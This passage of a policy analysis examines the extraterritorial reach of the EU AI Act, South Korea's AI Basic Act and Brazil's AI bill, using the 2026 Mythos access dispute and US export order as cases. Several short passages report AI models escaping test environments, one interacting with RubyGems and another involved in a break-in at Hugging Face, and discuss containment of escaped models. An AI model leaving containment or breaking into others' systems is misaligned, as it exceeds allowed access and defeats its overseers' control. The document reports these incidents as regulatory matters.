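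Politicians are arguing over whether the exception should cover AI training. A July 2025 study for the European Parliament, which Milejska summarises, found that mass training goes well beyond what the exception was meant for, and recommended requiring developers to get permission first. The Parliament has been considering compulsory licences, according to the think tank CEPA, while the Commission's Virkkunen has insisted that the exception applies. Requiring prior permission would make the territorial dispute much more serious. If recital 106 applied the new rule to training abroad, a company training in California would need a licence for every protected article before it could sell the model in Germany, whereas today it only has to leave out articles with an opt-out.

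### How a product behaves and how somebody made it

The model works much the same for the German customer in the example whether or not the developer respected the newspaper's opt-out. The American shrimp ban was similar, because shrimp taste the same whether or not turtles drowned in the nets. A rule against chatbots revealing their users' medical records is different because it concerns what the product does to people in the state that makes the rule.

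Rules of this second kind are easier to justify. A state is responsible for the safety of its own public, and no foreign government has an equally good claim to decide what may be sold there. When a rule concerns how a product was made, the country where it was made usually has its own law, and its voters may have chosen a different balance. A rule on production can still be justified, particularly if the production harms people in the regulating state. The German newspaper, for example, is in Europe and may lose readers to the model. But the state then has to defend the rule by pointing to that harm, because the sale alone doesn't justify it.

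The duty to test a model for catastrophic risks before release is a rule on the product rather than on its production, even though the developer does the testing in its own laboratory before anybody in Europe can use the model. A carmaker may crash-test its cars in Michigan to find out what will happen on the road in Lisbon. Similarly, a developer tests whether a model can help someone build a bioweapon to find out what the model could do once people have it. The likely victims are mostly bystanders, but product rules have long protected bystanders too, which is one reason cars must have working brakes.

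Some safety duties, such as rules on how a company guards its model against theft or contains it during a test, govern the company's conduct at home. The EU can't justify these rules by what the finished product does to European customers, but it can point to the harm a stolen or escaped model could do in Europe. Such a model can attack a hospital in Lisbon from anywhere. That is a much stronger connection to the EU than a newspaper's lost licence fee, and it doesn't depend on a sale, as the AI Act's duties do.

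## Claude Mythos in 2026: a model Europe could neither inspect nor keep

The AI Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public in Europe or anywhere else. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company thought a general release would make large cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

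### Who could test Mythos Preview

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* counts 12 American technology companies in the inner circle, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic staff had access to the model for at least six weeks before the announcement, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

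The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its assessment the week after the announcement. It found a significant advance in hacking ability but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. CEPS reports that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time.

EU countries knew much less. The news site Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The company had explained to the German agency how the model worked but had not let it test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic because the company had signed the Code of Practice, but the office did not say whether it had access to Mythos.

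A month later the Commission was still asking for access to the model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported that it had met Anthropic four or five times without getting it. Large American banks already had the model, but European banks did not. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* called the offer welcome but pointed out that it left European regulators relying on whatever companies chose to volunteer.

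Schaefer's article contains two explanations for Anthropic's reluctance. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that the company wanted only the best outside testers and as few leaks as possible, and that the AI Office was still an "unknown quantity". The other explanation is that Washington opposed any wider access on security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models Europe saw.

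At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The Commission's Virkkunen told the European Parliament that from August access to models would be mandatory where necessary, Agence Europe reported.

### The export directive of 12 June

In June Anthropic gave a newer model, Mythos 5, to approved partners and released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse, to the public. Three days after that release, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

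Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers the same day. It said this was the only way to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality quickly enough. Bradford's point about products that a company can't divide between markets applies here too, since a rule meant for foreigners also took the models away from Americans.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had described a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic said the examples it had seen exposed a few minor, known flaws that rival models could also find. The company argued that if the government recalled every model over a problem like this, almost no developer could release a new one. It accepted that the state should be able to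 block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. European officials could not easily judge it because the government had not published its evidence.

The Commission could do little about the order. Its enforcement powers would not take effect for another seven weeks, and they would only let it restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. The Act does not let it force a company to keep supplying one. In the longer term, the EU aims to depend less on foreign developers. Its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, as quoted in Tech Policy Press, calls for "sovereign" European frontier models and warns that Europe will otherwise remain a "vulnerable user" of other people's models.

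The US government relaxed the order in stages. In late June it let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

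Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, though ICTbusiness's *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that Anthropic was working with the US government to approve more. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Euronews's *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after the model's release to its first partners. CEPS had listed ENISA among the recipients of Mythos in mid-June, so the agency may already have had the earlier Preview.

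It's hard to say whether the AI Act helped ENISA get access. The Commission's powers took effect about five weeks before it announced that access, but Anthropic's invitation predated those powers, and wider access seems to have depended partly on Washington. ENISA is also not the regulator, though it gives the Commission technical support on cybersecurity.

### Does the Act cover a model that is not for sale in Europe?

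Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. CEPA similarly suggested that a closed research preview might keep the model outside the Act altogether.

That may be too generous to Anthropic. A developer can place a model on the market without offering it to the public. If a Glasswing company used Mythos Preview in its Dublin office, the Commission could argue that Anthropic had made the model available in the EU. Anthropic could answer that giving a few partners access for security work is not supplying the EU market. The release of Fable 5 gave the Commission a better argument. CEPS describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails. If the two share the same underlying model, Anthropic placed that model on the EU market when it released Fable 5 there.

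A model that never leaves the company is a harder case. California's SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use, but the AI Act doesn't expressly state whether it does. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, goes through the arguments in detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). He notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and that a company might keep a model to itself permanently. He is particularly interested in models that help build their successors. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a developer's most capable research assistant may well be an unreleased model.

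The Commission's guidelines fill this gap with a test, which the law firm Freshfields sets out along with the more ordinary ways of reaching the market. A company that supplies a model to nobody still places it on the EU market if it uses the model for internal processes that do either of two things:

- they are essential for providing a product or service to others;
- they affect the rights of people in the EU.

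Suppose a Californian developer doesn't release its strongest model. If that model screens every message European customers send to the company's chatbot, the chatbot arguably can't operate without it, so the model meets the first condition. If the model ranks applicants for jobs in the Dublin office, it meets the second. If it only summarises staff meetings in San Francisco, it meets neither.

But suppose the model writes much of the code and training data for the next model, which the company will sell in Europe. The first model is essential in the sense that the next would be different, or late, without it. But the company could say the same of its engineers' laptops, and the word "essential" doesn't set a clear limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says only that each case needs its own assessment.

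The test also has a weak legal basis. It comes from recital 97, which excludes models used only internally if they meet neither condition. The guidelines reverse this exclusion and treat internal models that meet either condition as being on the market. Like recital 106 on copyright, recital 97 can't create a duty by itself, and the Act's articles define placing on the market in terms of supply. A company that runs its own model on its own computers arguably hasn't supplied it to anyone.

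Pistillo finds two other ways the Act can apply. It applies to a provider that puts an AI *system* into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A system is roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable, so a company whose Dublin staff use an internal assistant may have put a system into service there. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use a system's output. Neither provision is likely to cover a research model that only people in San Francisco use and whose output stays there.

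### The exemptions for research

Two parts of Article 2 support the companies. Article 2(8) excludes testing and development before release, and the companies could invoke it over the July accidents. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accompanies Pistillo's memorandum, in which he tries to reconcile these provisions. He thinks the Act most plausibly excludes research and testing done before a company starts using a model internally, but applies after that unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. A model that also writes product code or handles legal paperwork would therefore be covered.

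Under this reading, neither exemption is redundant, but AI companies could rarely use the research exemption, because almost all their research is meant to lead to a product eventually. A judge might doubt that the legislature intended an exemption so narrow that it hardly ever covered the main developers of AI. But a broad exemption would let a company avoid the Act by calling its most powerful model a research tool.

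The Commission told Soares that the duties on an advanced model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pistillo separates the question of what a developer must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a model that is never released. The Commission's answer addresses only the first. In its FAQ, the Commission is narrower on one point, telling providers to notify the AI Office of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

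The best policy argument for coverage is that a stolen or escaped model is dangerous whether or not it is on sale, and the danger begins while only the developer's staff can use it. The objection is that the EU would then be regulating a laboratory in California because of harm that might happen, which is a weaker connection to the EU than a product on sale in Lisbon.

Even if the EU has legal authority over internal models, its leverage depends on whether their developers sell other products in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both do, so they would have a strong reason to comply if the EU's top court held that the Act covers internal models. A laboratory that sold nothing in Europe could ignore the ruling.

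### An internal model and the Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved two OpenAI models, would be a good test case. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

The result under the guidelines' first condition depends on what else OpenAI did with the model. If staff used it only for experiments, it was probably not essential to any product. If they also used it to help build or check the models behind ChatGPT, the Commission could argue that it was essential, though the difficulty about laptops would apply here too.

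The second condition looks easier to meet, because Hugging Face has users in the EU and a break-in that exposed their personal data would affect their rights. But the guidelines require the company's internal *process* to affect people's rights, and OpenAI's process was a test in what it believed was a closed environment. A court would have to decide whether an accident during a process counts as part of it. It would be odd if a model that broke into other people's computers affected their rights less than one that sorted job applications, so the Commission is probably right on this point.

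OpenAI could then rely on the research exemption. On Pistillo's reading, calling the model a "research model" wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI would have to show that scientific research was its only purpose. OpenAI could also argue that the whole episode was testing before release. None of this would protect the second model if OpenAI already sold it in Europe, so the Commission could investigate the incident even if it lost the argument about the first model.

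Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, which OpenAI did, but might not require a report next time. The duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident", as the version published by LawAI explains. An earlier case shows how much this leaves to the company. In May, OpenAI models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. Soares writes that the Act required a report on that too, and that Brussels has acknowledged OpenAI didn't file one.

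Regulators may have no other way of learning that an internal model exists. The Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation and has set up a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). It also uses information requests to ask companies whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of, according to October remarks by Virkkunen that Constantin reported.

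If the Commission found a serious problem, its usual remedy would be to take the model off the EU market, which achieves nothing if the model was never there. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until the company solves the safety problem. This would improve safety outside Europe as well, but the EU would in effect be supervising an American laboratory.

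### Market rules, technical skill and direct command

The EU, Britain and the United States each had a different kind of influence over Anthropic in 2026.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of influence | Conditions on selling in Europe | Skilled testers whom companies trust | Legal authority over a company at home |
| What it obtained | Meetings in spring, an invitation for ENISA, and Mythos 5 for ENISA by September | Tests of Mythos Preview in April and a part in testing Fable 5's safeguards before release | Both models switched off in a day, then talks on terms for their return |
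| Main weakness | Little hold over a model that is not for sale | No power to demand access or changes | Foreigners have no say in how it is used |

Britain's influence came from an institute with £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The Decoder reports that the AI Office struggled to hire because its pay scales were rigid and its hiring process was so slow that candidates took other jobs. The British institute could pay more than standard government rates.

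But access that depends on goodwill can end when the company or its government changes its mind. The June order covered all foreign nationals, so it applied to British and French officials alike. Anthropic had let the institute help test Fable 5's safeguards only weeks earlier.

The United States had by far the most influence. Anthropic disagreed with its order but complied within hours, and could not leave the country as a company can leave a foreign market. The order was also crude, because it interrupted a service with hundreds of millions of users. The people outside the United States who lost access had no vote for the government that issued it.

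Critics of the EU think the case shows its leverage failed. CEPA calls Europe's exclusion a rational choice by Anthropic and blames it on a decade of misguided regulation, a lack of expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press says Europe confuses the ability to make rules with the ability to shape AI. The facts give this view a lot of support. Although the EU had the world's most comprehensive AI law and one of its largest markets, its public institutions spent weeks asking to see a model that might threaten European banks and hospitals. Then another government cut off European customers' access to a related model without consulting them.

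The claim that regulation drove Anthropic away is weaker. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the American public too, and it released Fable 5 in Europe when the Act's duties were already in force. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic wasn't trying to sell Mythos Preview to the European public, so the EU had little profit to threaten.

Defenders of the law say the EU lacked people who could evaluate the model. The Decoder points out that Anthropic had signed the Code and was willing to cooperate, and concludes that Europe had no counterpart able to work at the same technical level. CEPS thinks the legal text already covers most of what is needed, and wants an AI Office that can test models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports. The Commission also didn't have its enforcement powers until August, so the spring was not a fair test of them.

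This argument is persuasive about the spring, since Britain got access without any law like the AI Act. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered its model to the same understaffed Commission that Anthropic kept waiting. The companies' own choices and Washington's opposition must have mattered as well. The argument also doesn't apply to June, when Fable 5 stopped running in London despite Britain's better testers, so having better testers would not have kept it running in Lisbon either.

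The American government has since built a more regular system for deciding which models companies may release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Office would need Washington's permission before its evaluators could see an unreleased model, however many evaluators it hired.

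## South Korea, Brazil and countries with small markets

The EU has about 450 million fairly prosperous consumers, and the Commission still had to ask Anthropic repeatedly for access to Mythos. Most governments have much less to bargain with. South Korea, with about 52 million people, has an AI law that covers foreign developers. Brazil, with about 213 million, has been debating one since 2023. Many other countries have such small markets that a frontier developer would lose little by leaving them.

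### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and Article 4 applies it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. The Seoul lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explains that a company with no server or office in the country still falls under the Act if it offers a service in Korean or earns money from Korean users. Article 4 thus bases jurisdiction on effects, apparently without the limits that the EU's top court set in the Intel case. Read literally, it might cover a model that its developer never offered in Korea but that broke into a Korean company's computers. The EU would find it much harder to claim authority over such a model.

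The main duties depend on what a company offers:

- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users so in advance and label some of what it produces, such as realistic video.
- Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, need risk-management plans, human oversight and records.
- Developers of the largest advanced systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the government.

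One system can fall under both the second and third sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

The third set applies to systems that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's SB 53, and that also meet other criteria. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens exceeds that threshold, since it takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the other criteria. A draft notice described in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, also combined the computing threshold with risk-based tests.

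### Who has to appoint a representative

A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million);
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- it had an average of at least a million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year;
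- the government has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation.

The representative submits the developer's safety results, asks the ministry whether a product counts as high-impact, and helps the developer meet its duties on high-impact AI, including by checking that documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the Act treats the violation as the developer's.

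The ZDNet Korea article *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that by August 2026 only Anthropic had completed the filing for a domestic representative. Google had applied and was supplying missing details, while OpenAI and others had not finished filing. The science ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask why they were late.

The companies may be able to argue that the duty doesn't apply to them, because it is for companies without an office in Korea, and Google and OpenAI have Korean subsidiaries. But a ministry official told ZDNet Korea that a company still needs a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. People in the industry gave other reasons for the delay. They said the companies were already talking to the ministry, and some may be waiting to see whether parliament changes the rules. A bill from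 May would give priority to a company's own Korean subsidiary as its representative. Under Korea's privacy law, 16 foreign firms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or another company as their representative although they had Korean subsidiaries. The privacy regulator advised them to switch.

### A fine of 20 million won

Appointing a representative is cheap, so cost can't explain the delay, but the penalty for not appointing one is even less of a worry. It is 20 million won, about $13,000, and does not rise for a second or third violation. That is 0.2% of a year's AI sales for a company that only just meets the condition on AI revenue, and 0.002% of total revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won.

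The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $21,000, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The EU's maximum for Microsoft is about 400,000 times as much. Korea can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost far more than the fine. OpenAI said in 2025 that Korea had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States. But the fine for disobeying a suspension order is also at most 30 million won, so the threat depends on whether Korea could get app stores or network operators to block the service, as Italy did with DeepSeek's app.

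For now the government generally isn't collecting even these fines. American technology companies had objected to the draft rules through their trade association, CCIA (2025), which criticised the transparency duties, the impact assessments and the way officials would decide which systems were high-impact. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised flexible enforcement and a pause in fines. The pause lasts at least a year. The ministry will also mostly hold off on investigations unless a system causes serious harm, such as loss of life.

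*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes official documents that describe the pause as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium." That is a fair description of 2026, though companies that expect fines later still have a reason to prepare. The law costs American companies little, so the US government had little reason to fight it, and its advice to exporters is mild. The International Trade Administration calls the regime flexible, contrasts it with the "more prescriptive EU model" and recommends that companies check their compliance before they launch in Korea.

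Korea has been more willing to press foreign companies through consumer law. In November 2026 its competition regulator told large foreign platforms, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, to appoint representatives by 21 January under a separate statute. Companies that fail to comply may face investigation after a three-month grace period (Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

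Some Korean officials are more worried about losing access to foreign models than about regulating them. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a senior presidential adviser on AI, warned in August that American export controls on the best models could return at any time, citing the June order on Mythos 5. He wants Korea to keep developing its own AI. Korea could command a Korean developer directly, which is a stronger power than any in the AI Basic Act, but this would help only if Koreans could use the developer's models instead of American ones.

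### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338 on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025 (official record of the Senado Federal). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that the report on the bill was unfinished and that the two houses still had to talk (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Congress then put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)), and in late November the Chamber had still not voted on it.

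The structure of Brazil's AI bill comes from the EU. The version before the Senate in December 2024 prohibited seven kinds of "excessive risk" system, with few exceptions, and put extra duties on twelve kinds of high-risk system, according to Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024). The Senate's amendments added duties for general-purpose AI based on "systemic risk" and excluded research, testing and development, DataGuidance reports. Both changes have close parallels in the EU Act.

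Brazil's AI bill is less explicit than South Korea's law about its reach over foreign developers. The opening articles of the original May 2023 text, reproduced in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), concern AI "in Brazil" and contain no clause on conduct abroad. But the text defines a provider as anyone who develops a system to put it on the market under their own name, without requiring them to be based in Brazil. The bill would therefore probably cover a Californian company that sold a hiring tool in São Paulo.

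The bill departs from the EU model most clearly on copyright. Companies would have to pay rights holders whenever they used protected works to train commercial AI, according to The Rio Times, whereas in Europe they may generally use works whose owners haven't opted out. If Brazil applied this payment rule to training in California, it would raise the same dispute as the EU's recital 106, with more money involved. A developer might respond by leaving Brazilian books and newspapers out of its training data, and Brazilians would get a model with less information about Brazil. The original bill also gave individuals more rights than the EU Act does. They could contest a system's decision and ask for an explanation, normally due within fifteen days.

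| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models | In force, with fines mostly on hold | Passed by the Senate, waiting in the Chamber |
| Which advanced models have extra safety duties | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26, with further criteria | Those posing "systemic risk" |
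| Highest fine for a model developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $21,000 | About $8.9 million |

Google, Meta and Brazil's national industry confederation opposed the bill in 2024, Brasil de Fato reported. The rapporteur cut some passages to get it through a Senate committee, amid a dispute over requiring AI systems to respect the integrity of information (Brasil de Fato). The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, describes a group of deputies close to the technology companies who delay votes for as long as they can, then try to remove the bill's substance and leave the difficult parts to later regulation.

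American pressure seems to have focused on a different bill, which would give Brazil's competition authority new powers over large platforms. Deputies were negotiating changes to it under that pressure in November, according to *Sob pressão dos EUA, Câmara negocia mudanças em projeto* (Verenicz, 2026). *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reports that the Chamber passed it anyway on 3 December and sent it to the Senate. So foreign pressure alone probably doesn't explain why the AI bill is stuck. The copyright dispute, the election and disagreements between the two houses are at least as plausible.

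### Copying a rule that companies already follow

A country with a small market can still get something from a developer if it asks for little that is new. Suppose a company expects to earn 20 million euros a year in a country. If the country demands a safety test that would cost 50 million, the company leaves. But if the EU already requires the same test, the company has already paid for it, and it will stay if the country asks only for a translated report and a local lawyer that together cost, say, 1 million.

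This is one reason for a small state to copy European law, which is known as the *de jure* Brussels effect. Copying it gives the government a right it would otherwise lack to see the report and ask questions. Korea's threshold has a similar advantage, because a developer that has prepared for California's SB 53 has already done much of the work of complying with Korea's law. The drawback is that the small state gets only what a larger one chose to demand. It also needs officials who can judge the answers, and even the EU has had trouble hiring them.

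### Rules made for somebody else

Brazil also shows how a copied rule can fit badly. The EU left social media recommendation systems off its list of high-risk AI because another European law, the Digital Services Act, already covered their systemic risks. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article on the Brazilian experience, points out that Brazil had no comparable law on platforms and that its bill to create one had stalled. If Brazil copied the EU's list, it would therefore leave those risks uncovered.

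European rules can affect people even in countries that don't copy them. Nigerians had no vote on the AI Act, but a Lagos firm that computes credit scores for a European lender may have to pay to comply with it. The borrowers protected by the rule are in Europe. Nigerian borrowers gain only if the firm uses the same safeguards for them, and neither the lender nor the Commission has much reason to check whether it does.

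European rules are worth welcoming because they can protect people in countries that spend nothing on enforcing them. When a developer makes its model harder to misuse, Kenyans benefit even if Kenya hasn't hired any evaluators. A government with few technical staff and many other problems might reasonably prefer this to passing a law it can't enforce. Kenyans benefit even if EU regulators give them no thought, as long as making a less safe version for Kenya would cost the developer more than it saved.

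That condition holds for safeguards built into a model, but often not for those in the service around it. In the privacy cases, OpenAI's form for objecting to training was for people in Europe, and Facebook moved its African and Asian users away from its European subsidiary. So people in small markets can expect the same weights and built-in refusals as Europeans, but not the same rights over their data or access to a regulator.

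People who rely on another jurisdiction's AI rules can also lose that protection without notice. When the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI in July 2026, it also delayed any benefit to a job applicant in Nairobi whose prospective employer used a European hiring system. Unlike European voters, the applicant had no representative in the EU to complain to.

### A tenth of the world's people

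The United Nations projects a world population of about 8.3 billion in 2026. The United States has about 343 million people and the EU about 450 million, so together they have:

(343 million + 450 million) ÷ 8.3 billion = 9.6%

| | People | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 million | 4.1% |
| EU | 450 million | 5.4% |
| Brazil | 213 million | 2.6% |
| South Korea | 52 million | 0.6% |
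| Everyone else | 7.24 billion | 87.3% |

For an American developer, outsiders are the roughly 7.96 billion people outside the United States, ignoring Americans who live abroad. The EU has 5.7% of them. Adding Brazil and South Korea brings the share to 9%, assuming both could use their markets as effectively as the EU, which neither has done so far. China, with about 1.4 billion people, is a special case. Its government commands Chinese developers directly, but Chinese citizens can't vote it out, and the leading American models are not officially on sale there.

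These figures overstate how many people have a say, because they include children and residents who can't vote. They also leave out Britain and Japan, which have valuable markets, and Britain has skilled testers too. But those two countries would add fewer than 200 million people. Most of the world's people would still have neither a vote in the developer's home country nor a government whose market the developer needs.

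### Could small countries bargain together?

Countries with small markets would have a better chance of keeping a developer if they adopted the same law. Suppose ten countries are each worth 10 million euros a year to a developer, and a safety requirement costs 50 million euros to meet. If one country imposes it alone, the developer leaves. If all ten adopt one law and accept one set of documents, the developer pays 50 million once to keep 100 million a year, so it stays. If they pass ten different laws that each cost 50 million to meet, it leaves all ten.

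The EU is the most successful example of countries pooling their influence. Malta has well under a million people and could hardly influence OpenAI by itself, but as a member state it shares in the influence of the whole bloc. In return, it has to accept a common enforcer and rules it might not have chosen.

Africa and Southeast Asia each have a regional document on data or AI, but neither document created a regulator that could shut a developer out of the whole regional market. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but did not get the fifteen ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to AI governance in 2024, which is voluntary for companies.

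Even with a common law, Africa's leverage would depend on how much its roughly 1.6 billion people spend on AI, which is much less per person than in Europe. African governments also compete for data centres and investment, so a developer could offer one of them a deal to stay out of the law.

Allying with a large market might work better. Leitão suggests that Brazil act with the Europeans in the G20 and the United Nations, which he thinks would give it strength it could hardly have alone. His example is a tax on large platforms' digital revenue. The president of the European Council proposed a 3% levy in November 2026, and a Brazilian senator had already proposed the same rate. A shared AI rule would be harder to negotiate because the partners would have to agree on which risks matter, not just on a percentage. Europe could also expect to write most of the rule, because it would bring most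 of the market.

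## American objections and trade retaliation

A country that joined the EU in a common AI rule would also be exposed to American retaliation. The United States is the EU's largest export market, which gives it leverage over European steelworks and carmakers, much as the EU's own market gives it leverage over American AI developers. The Trump administration used that leverage against European digital rules in 2025 and 2026, as China and the United States had used theirs over airline emissions. Most of the pressure concerned competition, online content and tax. American officials criticised European AI rules too, but none of their main tariff threats singled out the AI Act.

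### From the Paris speech to the visa bans

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's view of AI rules at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, took the speech as a rebuke to Europe's efforts to curb AI's risks. But the EU laws Vance criticised by name were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal and harmful content on online platforms.

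Ten days later President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), in which he complained that foreign governments had "increasingly exerted extraterritorial authority over American companies" (quoted at greater length by Regfollower, a tax news site). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists digital services taxes, which are national taxes on large platforms' revenue, and foreign "fines, practices, and policies" as possible grounds for tariffs. The latter phrase is broad enough to include the AI Act. The White House also objects there that countries tax American companies that are "generally not otherwise subject to foreign jurisdiction". That complaint would not fit the AI Act well, because a company that sells a model in Germany is subject to the law there for that sale.

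The most direct official objection to the AI Act came in April 2025, when the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Commission published the final Code that July anyway, and most of the large American developers signed it.

Also in July 2025, the US and the EU struck a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. They have given different accounts of what it says about digital regulation. The Commission said changes to its digital rules "were not on the table", according to Gizmodo's *EU Gets Cold Feet Over Google Fine*. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the deal contained language against discrimination toward American digital companies (Bloomberg's *Greer 'Disappointed' in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025)). Both accounts could be right, since the EU could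 promise not to discriminate without agreeing that it had done so before.

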